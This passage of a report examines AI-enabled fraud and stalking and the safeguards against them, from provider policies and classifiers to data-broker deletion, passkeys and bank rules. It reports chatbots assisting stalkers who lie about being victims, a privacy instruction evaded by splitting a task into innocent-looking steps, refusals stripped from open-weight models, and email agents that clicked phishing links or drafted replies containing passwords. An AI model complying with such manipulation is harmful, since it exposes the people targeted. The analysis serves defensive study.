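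A company can measure an ability without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, but the company's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' tests and safeguards, compares their hacking skills with those of earlier models on several benchmarks. Anthropic could publish similar results for fraud, such as how many conversations a model can keep up at once and at what cost.

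### Thresholds for common but limited harms

One argument for a fraud threshold is that frauds, though rarely catastrophic individually, together cost Americans billions of dollars a year. A threshold would also require a company to find out before release what a model can do, which a refusal test does not measure. Knowing this matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals.

One argument against a capability threshold for fraud is that there is no obvious place to set it. A weapons threshold marks the point where a model helps people do something they couldn't do before. Fraudsters already succeed without models, and a better model mostly lets them reach more people at lower cost. The skills involved are also ordinary. A model that writes persuasively in many languages and remembers a long conversation is useful to scammers and sales teams for the same reasons.

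A company could set the threshold by cost instead of skill. For example, a model might cross it when one person can use the model to run a thousand convincing scam conversations for less than a certain sum. The cost is easy to measure, but it is hard to measure how convincing the conversations are, because simulated victims are poor substitutes for real ones.

Another objection is that one company's threshold may only send fraudsters to a rival's model. Anthropic similarly argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. The problem is worse for fraud, because a scammer can use any model that is good enough, not just the best one.

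A company that runs its own model can also correct mistakes after release. It can see some of the fraud, close accounts and add safeguards, whereas nobody can undo a biological attack. This makes a threshold less urgent for fraud than for weapons, though later fixes don't help people who have already lost their savings. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw the copies. Any test meant to affect the release of such a model has to be done before release.

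## Safeguards run by model providers

Suppose a man gives a chatbot Joan Tipton's name and employer and asks it to find her address. He may be a stalker, a process server delivering court papers, or an old friend sending a wedding invitation. A company that runs its own model can act before, during and after the model's answer, but at each point it has only some of the information it needs to tell which of these he is.

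### Usage policies

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) both have rules on private individuals, impersonation and legal advice. OpenAI's policies have been in force since 20 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private individuals | No dossiers "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target" | No attempts to profile people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization" |
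| Impersonation | No posing as real people to mislead, or as a human | No "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" |
| Legal advice | "A qualified person must meaningfully review" advice before someone relies on it | No tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional |

Anthropic's rule on dossiers depends on the user's purpose, so the stalker breaks it but the friend does not. OpenAI's rule depends on authorization, and Tipton has authorized none of them. Read literally, that rule also prohibits the process server's request, unless an address in a public register doesn't count as private. Repeated requests are easier to judge because Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bans using agents to track people's movements without notification or consent, whatever the reason.

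OpenAI has narrowed its rule on legal advice. According to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the October 2025 version banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" and did not mention tools built for others. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft their own motion, as a woman did in the dispute behind Nippon Life's lawsuit, does not break the current rule. Using an agent to file motions that nobody checks would break a separate rule against automating high-stakes legal steps without human review.

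Neither company's policy specifically bans vexatious lawsuits. Both ban harassment, and Anthropic bans falsified government documents, which would include a forged court order. A policy can't stop anyone by itself, but honest users can learn the limits from it, and the provider can use it as grounds to close an account.

### The model's own judgment

The model receives the request and anything else the user has said, and developers publish guidelines for how it should respond. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) instructed the model to decline requests for private information even if it was available online. It allowed the model to give a public official's office telephone number but not a personal one. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's summary of the 2025 version, lists sensitive personal data as restricted content that a model may still transform if the user supplies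 it. A model could therefore translate a letter containing Tipton's address but not look up the address.

Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. Its document *Claude's Constitution* says that judgment adapts better to new situations, "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". An earlier Anthropic privacy document, since replaced, described training Claude to protect privacy, "particularly of non-public figures". Both approaches support telling the user about Tipton's conference talk and withholding her home address.

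Deciding whether to help is harder when the user gives a plausible reason. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, Claude should assume good intent when someone asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but be more hesitant when someone asks how to make a dangerous gas. By the same logic, a user who mentions court papers deserves more trust than one who asks when Tipton is home alone. But a stalker can also mention court papers, and the model can't check whether the reason is true.

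The model can instead give the user only what the stated reason requires. A woman checking on a man before a date needs to know whether his name, job and photographs are genuine, which she can find out without his address. The process server needs either an address or advice on asking the court to approve another way of delivering the papers. The advice is slower and less useful to him than an address, but it would not help a stalker find someone.

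These guidelines describe how models are meant to behave. OpenAI calls its Model Spec partly a target in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, and Anthropic admits that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. Products also differ widely, even when the harm is obvious, so a stalker refused by one chatbot can try another. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in every response and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Claude discouraged violence 76 percent of the time.

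### Search limits and classifiers

If the provider also runs the search tool, it can remove addresses from the results before the model reads them. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the model not to reveal them, since Wen and Li found that agents often retrieved a name and then withheld it. However, a filter that recognises streets and postcodes will miss a running club's attendance records. It also has no effect if a developer connects the model to a different search service. OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* explains how people can ask for their data to be removed from ChatGPT, but Tipton would have to repeat the request with every other provider.

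A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores text for signs of prohibited use. It can block an answer immediately or send the conversation for review. Anthropic uses classifiers to block answers in real time and notes that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke a rule.

Wrong flags are inevitable when most people who request an address have ordinary reasons. Suppose a provider gets a million requests for addresses in a month, and 1,000 of them come from stalkers. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the stalkers' requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest produces 900 correct flags and 19,980 wrong ones, or about 22 wrong flags for each correct one. Even these error rates are optimistic for a classifier that sees only one sentence, because a stalker and a friend may type the same request.

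A longer conversation can reveal more, such as anger at an ex-partner or questions about when she is alone. But a user can spread the work over many steps that each look innocent, such as summarizing a web page or comparing two job histories. Chen and colleagues' agent got past a standing privacy instruction this way. A provider has to connect the steps to catch such a task, which it can't do if some of them run on another company's model.

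### Account review and bans

Reviewers who look at a whole account can see how many people a user has searched for, how quickly, and whether other accounts behave the same way. This kind of review works best against people who need many targets, such as fraudsters, and worst against a stalker with one target, even though a single wrong answer in that case can put somebody in physical danger.

Anthropic can warn users, slow or limit their access, or suspend or ban them. OpenAI also removes access, and lets users appeal. A ban stops further use of the account, but the user still has any address they have already found. Anthropic forbids banned users from returning through another account, but can enforce this only if it recognises them. Bans disrupt an organised group that loses dozens of working accounts more than they disrupt someone who loses a newly opened free account.

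### Chatbots and questions about stalking

Victims and abusers ask about the same phones and apps, so the subject of a question about tracking devices is a poor guide to whether a model should refuse it. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots on 193 questions from earlier research and the forums Reddit and Quora. Two were general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others, Ruth and Aimee, are made for victims of partner abuse, and the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

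The study dates from February 2026 and received press coverage in October in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026). Despite that headline, most of the study, including 139 of its questions, concerns advice to victims. Experts graded GPT-4o's answers to all 139 and the other chatbots' answers to a subset of 43. They found 86 percent of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect.

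The most common safety problem was a missing warning. In 88 cases the chatbots did not warn the victim not to alert the abuser while she collected evidence, and in 80 they did not say that changes such as locking him out of an account could make him more dangerous. The chatbots built for victims did no better overall than the general ones. Experts rated 74 percent of Aimee's answers unsafe, compared with 54 percent of GPT-4o's.

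The other 54 questions seemed to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner. All four chatbots gave answers that could help an abuser. Ruth and Aimee each answered two-thirds of these questions, but that fraction appears to rest on only six questions per chatbot. The researchers hand-checked 49 answers from each, and 43 of those were to victims' questions. Four out of six is compatible with a true rate of about 30 to 90 percent. The paper gives no rate for GPT-4o or Claude.

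Every question also had an introduction presenting the user as a victim or as someone with a legitimate need for help. The test therefore shows how chatbots respond to an abuser who lies about his situation. An abuser who asked openly might get more refusals, and newer models may also do better. Nobody compared the answers with search engine results, so the study does not measure uplift.

Prakash and colleagues point out that stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone's phone, can have the same functions as a parental-control app. The two differ in consent and in who has power over whom. Models often treated parental-control apps as legitimate because app stores allow them. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* recommends that developers consider who controls the device and whether access is consensual. A model can ask the user about both, but an abuser can answer as convincingly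 as a victim.

### Who bears the cost of stricter rules

If a provider refused every question about tracking, victims would lose a source of help they can reach at night and in secret. Prakash and colleagues know of only three clinics in the United States that specialize in technology-enabled abuse. Bad advice is dangerous too, so the study supports improving answers more than refusing more often. A model that explains how to find a tracker but refuses to explain how to hide one would protect most victims, though an abuser can learn something from the explanation.

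Journalists often investigate people who would never consent to it. A reporter tracing the owner of an anonymous fraud site does much the same work as a member of a harassment forum who wants to expose a critic. Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules unless the purpose is one it prohibits. OpenAI has no general exemption for journalism, but it can grant exceptions to particular partners.

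Researchers face a similar problem because they have to attempt the misuse they are measuring. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic requires permission to bypass its safeguards. A strictly enforced ban could prevent tests like Wen and Li's and stop outsiders from discovering that a safeguard doesn't work.

Verified access would reduce some of these problems. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards, but its policy mentions no equivalent for people who trace individuals. A licensed process server could qualify fairly easily, but a freelance reporter would have more trouble, and a victim should not have to prove abuse to a software company before she gets advice. Some stalkers would also qualify, because a license doesn't show why its holder wants to trace someone.

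### The privacy cost of monitoring

To connect steps that look innocent individually, a provider has to keep and examine more of what its users write. Users write about illnesses, legal trouble and violent partners, and sometimes a person reads these messages. Novaknown's *ChatGPT Ads Can Find You by Your Prompts and Your Phone Number* (2026) mentions reporting by 404 Media that humans review ChatGPT conversations. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's privacy policy has since July 2026 allowed it to give conversations to the police without a court order, on its own "good faith belief" that this is warranted.

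Chat data already reaches outsiders for reasons unrelated to safety. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited the websites of 42 AI chat platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers and nine leaked users' exact prompts. Many also sent trackers the user's email address, which can link a conversation to a name. These leaks come from advertising and analytics software, so reducing safety monitoring would not stop them. A victim who confides in a chatbot may be exposed in the same way. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a finding that 16 of 36 chatbots built to help with domestic violence had no privacy policy.

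Monitoring is easiest to justify for accounts that search for many unrelated people, because automated counts can identify most suspects before anyone reads a message. It is much harder to justify for single requests. At the error rates in the invented example, reviewers would read the conversations of 22 innocent people to find one stalker, and some of the 22 would be victims.

### Open-weight models

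When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer can't see the request, filter the search results or close an account. The model's license may forbid harassment, but the developer has no way of knowing when someone breaks it. The model's trained refusals remain only until somebody removes them, as people had done with two models in the UK fraud test.

People can also train a new model on a closed model's outputs, and the new model may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI bans the use of its models' outputs to train competing models, partly because such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over".

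Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor and ban them much as OpenAI can. A stalker who wants to avoid this must run the model himself, which takes suitable hardware and enough skill to connect the model to a search service. This will deter some people, but a ready-made tool from a harassment forum removes most of the work. The search company can still see his queries, but they may look harmless because they mention only a water company, a running club and a woman's name.

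## Protections that do not depend on the model

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer still needs pages for the model to read. If the goal is money, the messages must also arrive, someone must believe them, and a payment must go through. Other people control these steps and can interrupt the attack regardless of the model.

### Deleting data held by brokers

Data brokers collect and sell information about people who have never dealt with them. A stalker may be able to buy a target's home address from a broker even if the target's employer and running club never published it. Under California's Delete Act of 2023, a resident can send a single deletion request to every registered broker through a state website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The site opened in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August.

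The state's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, explains the procedure in *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026). A resident enters details such as email addresses, and the platform hashes them, converting each into a random-looking string of characters. The same address always produces the same string. At least every 45 days, each broker downloads the strings, hashes its own records in the same way and looks for matches. When a broker finds a match, it must delete all non-exempt data it holds about that person, and delete the data again if it collects it later.

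Hashing keeps names and addresses out of the files that brokers download, but it makes matching strict. If someone submits only a new email address, a broker that knows them only by an old one finds no match, because the two hashes differ. CalPrivacy therefore advises people to enter as many details as they can. If a detail matches several people, the broker must stop selling their data but may keep it.

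Before the platform existed, Californians had to contact each broker separately, and most brokers received few requests, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*. CalPrivacy's *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026) reported more than 300,000 sign-ups by June. *The Fine Print* (Tobin, 2026), a column on a privacy app company's blog, quotes the agency's late-November figures of over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions per user. That is about 1.5 percent of Californians and at least 120 million deletions. If each of a user's deletions came from a different broker, the average user appeared in the records of nearly a third of the roughly 660 brokers that receive the requests.

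The brokers themselves report these deletions. Tobin points out that a broker can truthfully enter "record deleted" and still hold exempt data, data the person gave it directly, and backup copies. A broker that held one email address also counts the same as a broker that held a full profile.

The brokers' reports may be inaccurate. In CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), the agency's enforcement staff say they have seen brokers file incorrect registration details, which carries a fine of $200 a day. California had brought more than a dozen enforcement actions against brokers by August 2026, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2026). One company allegedly required people to supply part of their Social Security number before it would stop selling their data.

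The independent audits that the law requires every three years do not begin until 2028. Appel (2026) reports on the draft audit rules in *California privacy agency proposes independent audits for data brokers*. In The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026), two journalists asked readers to help test whether brokers comply. For now, the figures are good evidence that brokers are answering requests, but only weak evidence of how much data has been deleted.

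### What deletion cannot reach

Brokers may keep information that the government makes public, as JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live* notes. TechNadu's *California Launches DROP Centralized Data Deletion Tool for Residents* gives voter rolls and vehicle registration records as examples, and both can contain a home address.

The deletion requests also go only to brokers registered in California. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*, written with the Electronic Frontier Foundation in 2025, combined five state registries into a list of more than 750 brokers and found that some had registered in one state but not in others. Some of those gaps may be lawful, since states define brokers differently.

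The open web is a much larger gap. Chen and colleagues' profiling agent used only public pages, such as staff lists and conference programmes, published by organizations that are not brokers. The doxxing tools on harassment forums search stolen databases, whose operators will not respond to deletion requests.

CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a California law for ordinary businesses that buy data about their customers. From January 2027, a business that receives a deletion request will also have to delete data it got from third parties, which it can keep until then. The new law does not require a running club to take down its attendance records, because California's privacy act covers only businesses above a certain size and those that trade heavily in data.

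Deleting personal data probably protects people better against stalkers than against fraudsters. A stalker often needs one particular fact, such as an address, and may fail if no source of it remains, whereas a fraudster needs only one or two true details for a phishing email, and almost any will do.

### European rights

Joan Tipton lives in Leeds, so she can't use California's platform, but she has rights under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. She can ask an organization what data it holds about her, object to how it uses the data and, in many cases, have the data erased.

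| | California's Delete Act | EU and UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to delete | Registered data brokers | Almost any organization holding the data |
| How to ask | One request to all of them | A separate request to each |
| Time limit | Up to 90 days | Usually one month |
| Main exceptions | Public government records, data given directly | Free expression, legal duties, some public interests |

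The European right covers the pages that a profiling agent reads about a person, including those of her employer and her club. She can also ask a search engine to stop listing a page under her name. But she has to find each organization and argue with any that refuse. Someone in the records of 200 brokers would have to write 200 letters, work that California's platform removes. A profiling agent could help her find the pages, as one did for some of Chen and colleagues' volunteers.

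### A language model as a phishing filter

Ordinary spam filters may not stop personalized emails, and the university's filter in Braunschweig caught almost none of them. Heiding and colleagues tested whether a language model could do better. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. At a threshold of 50 percent, it detected 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and flagged no legitimate ones.

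The model caught 353 of the 363 phishing emails in the set. Only 18 emails were legitimate, all from the researchers' own inboxes. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of legitimate mail would still have about a one in 20 chance of letting all 18 through, so the test can't show that the false-positive rate is low enough for daily use.

The model caught 81 percent of the ordinary phishing emails from public databases, and all ten of its misses were in this group. It caught every email written by a language model and all nine written by human experts. One would expect the opposite, and the sender's address may explain the result. The model often gave the address as a reason for suspicion, and the researchers had sent their own emails from a custom domain. A message from a colleague's hijacked account would not contain that clue.

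The result also depends heavily on the model. GPT-4o caught only about a quarter of the same phishing emails, and only 15 percent of those that had gone to real volunteers. It also wrongly flagged two of the 18 legitimate emails. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Even a filter with a very low error rate will block many legitimate messages if it handles enough mail. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate messages, it holds back 1,000 out of a million, and one of those may be a job offer or a notice from a court. If the same mail includes 1,000 phishing emails and the filter catches 97.25 percent of them, about half of the messages it flags are legitimate. The filter could attach a warning instead of blocking the message, but people may stop reading the warnings if half of them are wrong.

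Screening emails with a language model cost between $3 and $9 per 1,000. An attacker pays three or four cents for a personalized email, but the defender also has to pay to screen legitimate mail. If one message in 1,000 is phishing, the defender spends $3 to $9 for every three or four cents the attacker spends. Heiding and colleagues still estimate that most models would prevent more in losses than they cost to run. An organization could spend less by using a cheap filter first and sending only doubtful messages to the model.

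### When the reader is also a model

When an AI agent manages someone's inbox, a phishing email has to deceive the agent instead of the person. For the AgentPhishing benchmark of October 2026, Tan and colleagues adapted emails to six agents. They then used what had worked to produce a general set of 20 emails, 11 of them phishing, and gave it to nine other agents.

Four of the nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, detected at most one of the 11 phishing emails. They complied with five to ten of the requests, for example by clicking a link or drafting a reply that contained a password. The other five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, detected at least ten of the 11 emails, and only one complied with a request.

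The detection rates for the five stronger agents overstate how well they distinguished harmful emails from harmless ones. The researchers counted an email as detected if the agent reported, archived or ignored it, or unsubscribed from the sender. These agents also did one of these things with seven to nine of the nine harmless emails. Archiving a harmless email is often reasonable, but an agent that archived everything would have a perfect detection rate. The agents reported between one and five of the harmless emails, and these reports are clearer false alarms. Their low compliance is therefore better evidence of safety than their detection rate.

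The agents tended to miss emails that seemed to continue ongoing work and to catch those that relied on urgency or authority. When the researchers replaced the references to ongoing work with appeals to authority and urgency, GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 25 to 100 percent, though each rate comes from only about a dozen emails. Human participants in Francia and colleagues' study were also most willing to click when an email mentioned a real colleague and a shared project.

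An agent's owner can limit what it is able to do instead of relying on its judgment. An agent with no access to passwords can't send them to anybody, and a mail program can require the owner's approval before the agent follows a link or sends a file. These limits work equally well with a weak model, but each approval uses up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

### Training staff to recognise phishing

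Many employers send simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organization to different kinds of training or to none, and sent them ten simulated campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

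The subject of the email mattered far more than the training. About 2 percent of recipients clicked on a message about updating a password, while about 31 percent clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. Most people who reached a lesson spent a minute or less on it. Those who finished an interactive lesson did better afterwards, but they may already have been more careful.

In Braunschweig, personalization by small models raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points among comparable employees. The comparison is rough because the two workplaces differ, but it suggests that such training would not cancel out the extra clicks a model produces. Teaching people to look for spelling mistakes and urgent demands also helps less when a model writes fluent, unhurried messages.

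### Why a passkey defeats a fake login page

A passkey protects an account even when its owner is deceived. It replaces the password with a pair of linked numbers called keys. When Tipton sets one up for her work account, her phone creates both keys, gives the website the public one and keeps the private one. To log her in, the website sends her phone a random number, which the phone signs with the private key. The website then checks the signature with the public key.

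Suppose the fake conference email leads her to a perfect copy of her employer's login page. The attacker doesn't control the real web address, so the copy has to use a different one. Her browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address it is visiting and finds none, so she has nothing to give the attacker. Passing her a random number from the real website wouldn't help the attacker, because the signed reply includes the address of the page that requested it, and the real website would reject a reply made for the fake page.

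A six-digit code sent to Tipton's phone lacks this protection, because she can type it into the fake page and the attacker can enter it on the real one a few seconds later. With a passkey, the browser checks that the page's address matches the one the passkey was created for, so a more convincing email doesn't help the attacker log in.

Attackers can still get around a passkey. If the website also accepts a password, the fake page can ask for that instead. A caller can pose as Tipton and persuade the help desk to reset her account, and malicious software can take over a session after she has logged in. A passkey also doesn't protect people who send money willingly, as victims of romance scams do.

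### Call-backs and payment delays

Suppose Tipton gets a call from someone using a clone of her brother's voice, who says he has crashed his car and needs £2,000. She hangs up and dials the number she has had for her brother for years, and her real brother answers. The caller could control the voice, the story and even the number on her screen, but not where her own call went. A finance department can check a supplier's new bank details the same way, by calling the number in an old contract.

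The number for a call-back has to come from a source the attacker has not touched, so it can't come from the suspicious message. A chatbot is also a poor source. Strangers kept calling the Spanish man because Gemini had given out his number. A call-back also fails when the scammer isn't impersonating a real person. If a woman has chatted with an invented boyfriend for two months and calls his usual number, the scammer will answer.

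Delaying a payment helps because many frauds depend on panic. If a scammer poses as the victim's brother, a day's wait gives the real brother time to phone home. The bank also has time to notice that other customers have reported the receiving account, and to stop the payment before a money mule sends it on. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. Those three days offer little protection against a scammer who has spent months earning the victim's trust, unless the victim talks to someone else in that time. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, which is a reason to reserve them for unusual payments.

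### Reimbursement and fraud law

In October 2024 the UK also began requiring banks to repay up to £85,000 to most people tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. In the United States, three large banks behind the payment service Zelle repaid only a small share of such victims in 2023.

A refund helps the victim, but the fraudster keeps the money, so a high repayment rate does not show that fraud has fallen. The rule could still reduce fraud indirectly, because a receiving bank that has to pay half of each loss has a stronger reason to find and close mule accounts. A shortage of these accounts limits fraud more than difficulty writing good messages does. The rule could also increase fraud if customers who expect a refund take less care, which is partly why the UK rule excludes people who were grossly negligent.

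Fraud is a crime whether a person or a model writes the messages, so a separate offence of fraud by AI would add little. The harder problem is catching the people responsible, many of whom work abroad under false names, and some of whom are themselves victims of trafficking. Regulators can locate and fine banks and data brokers much more easily.
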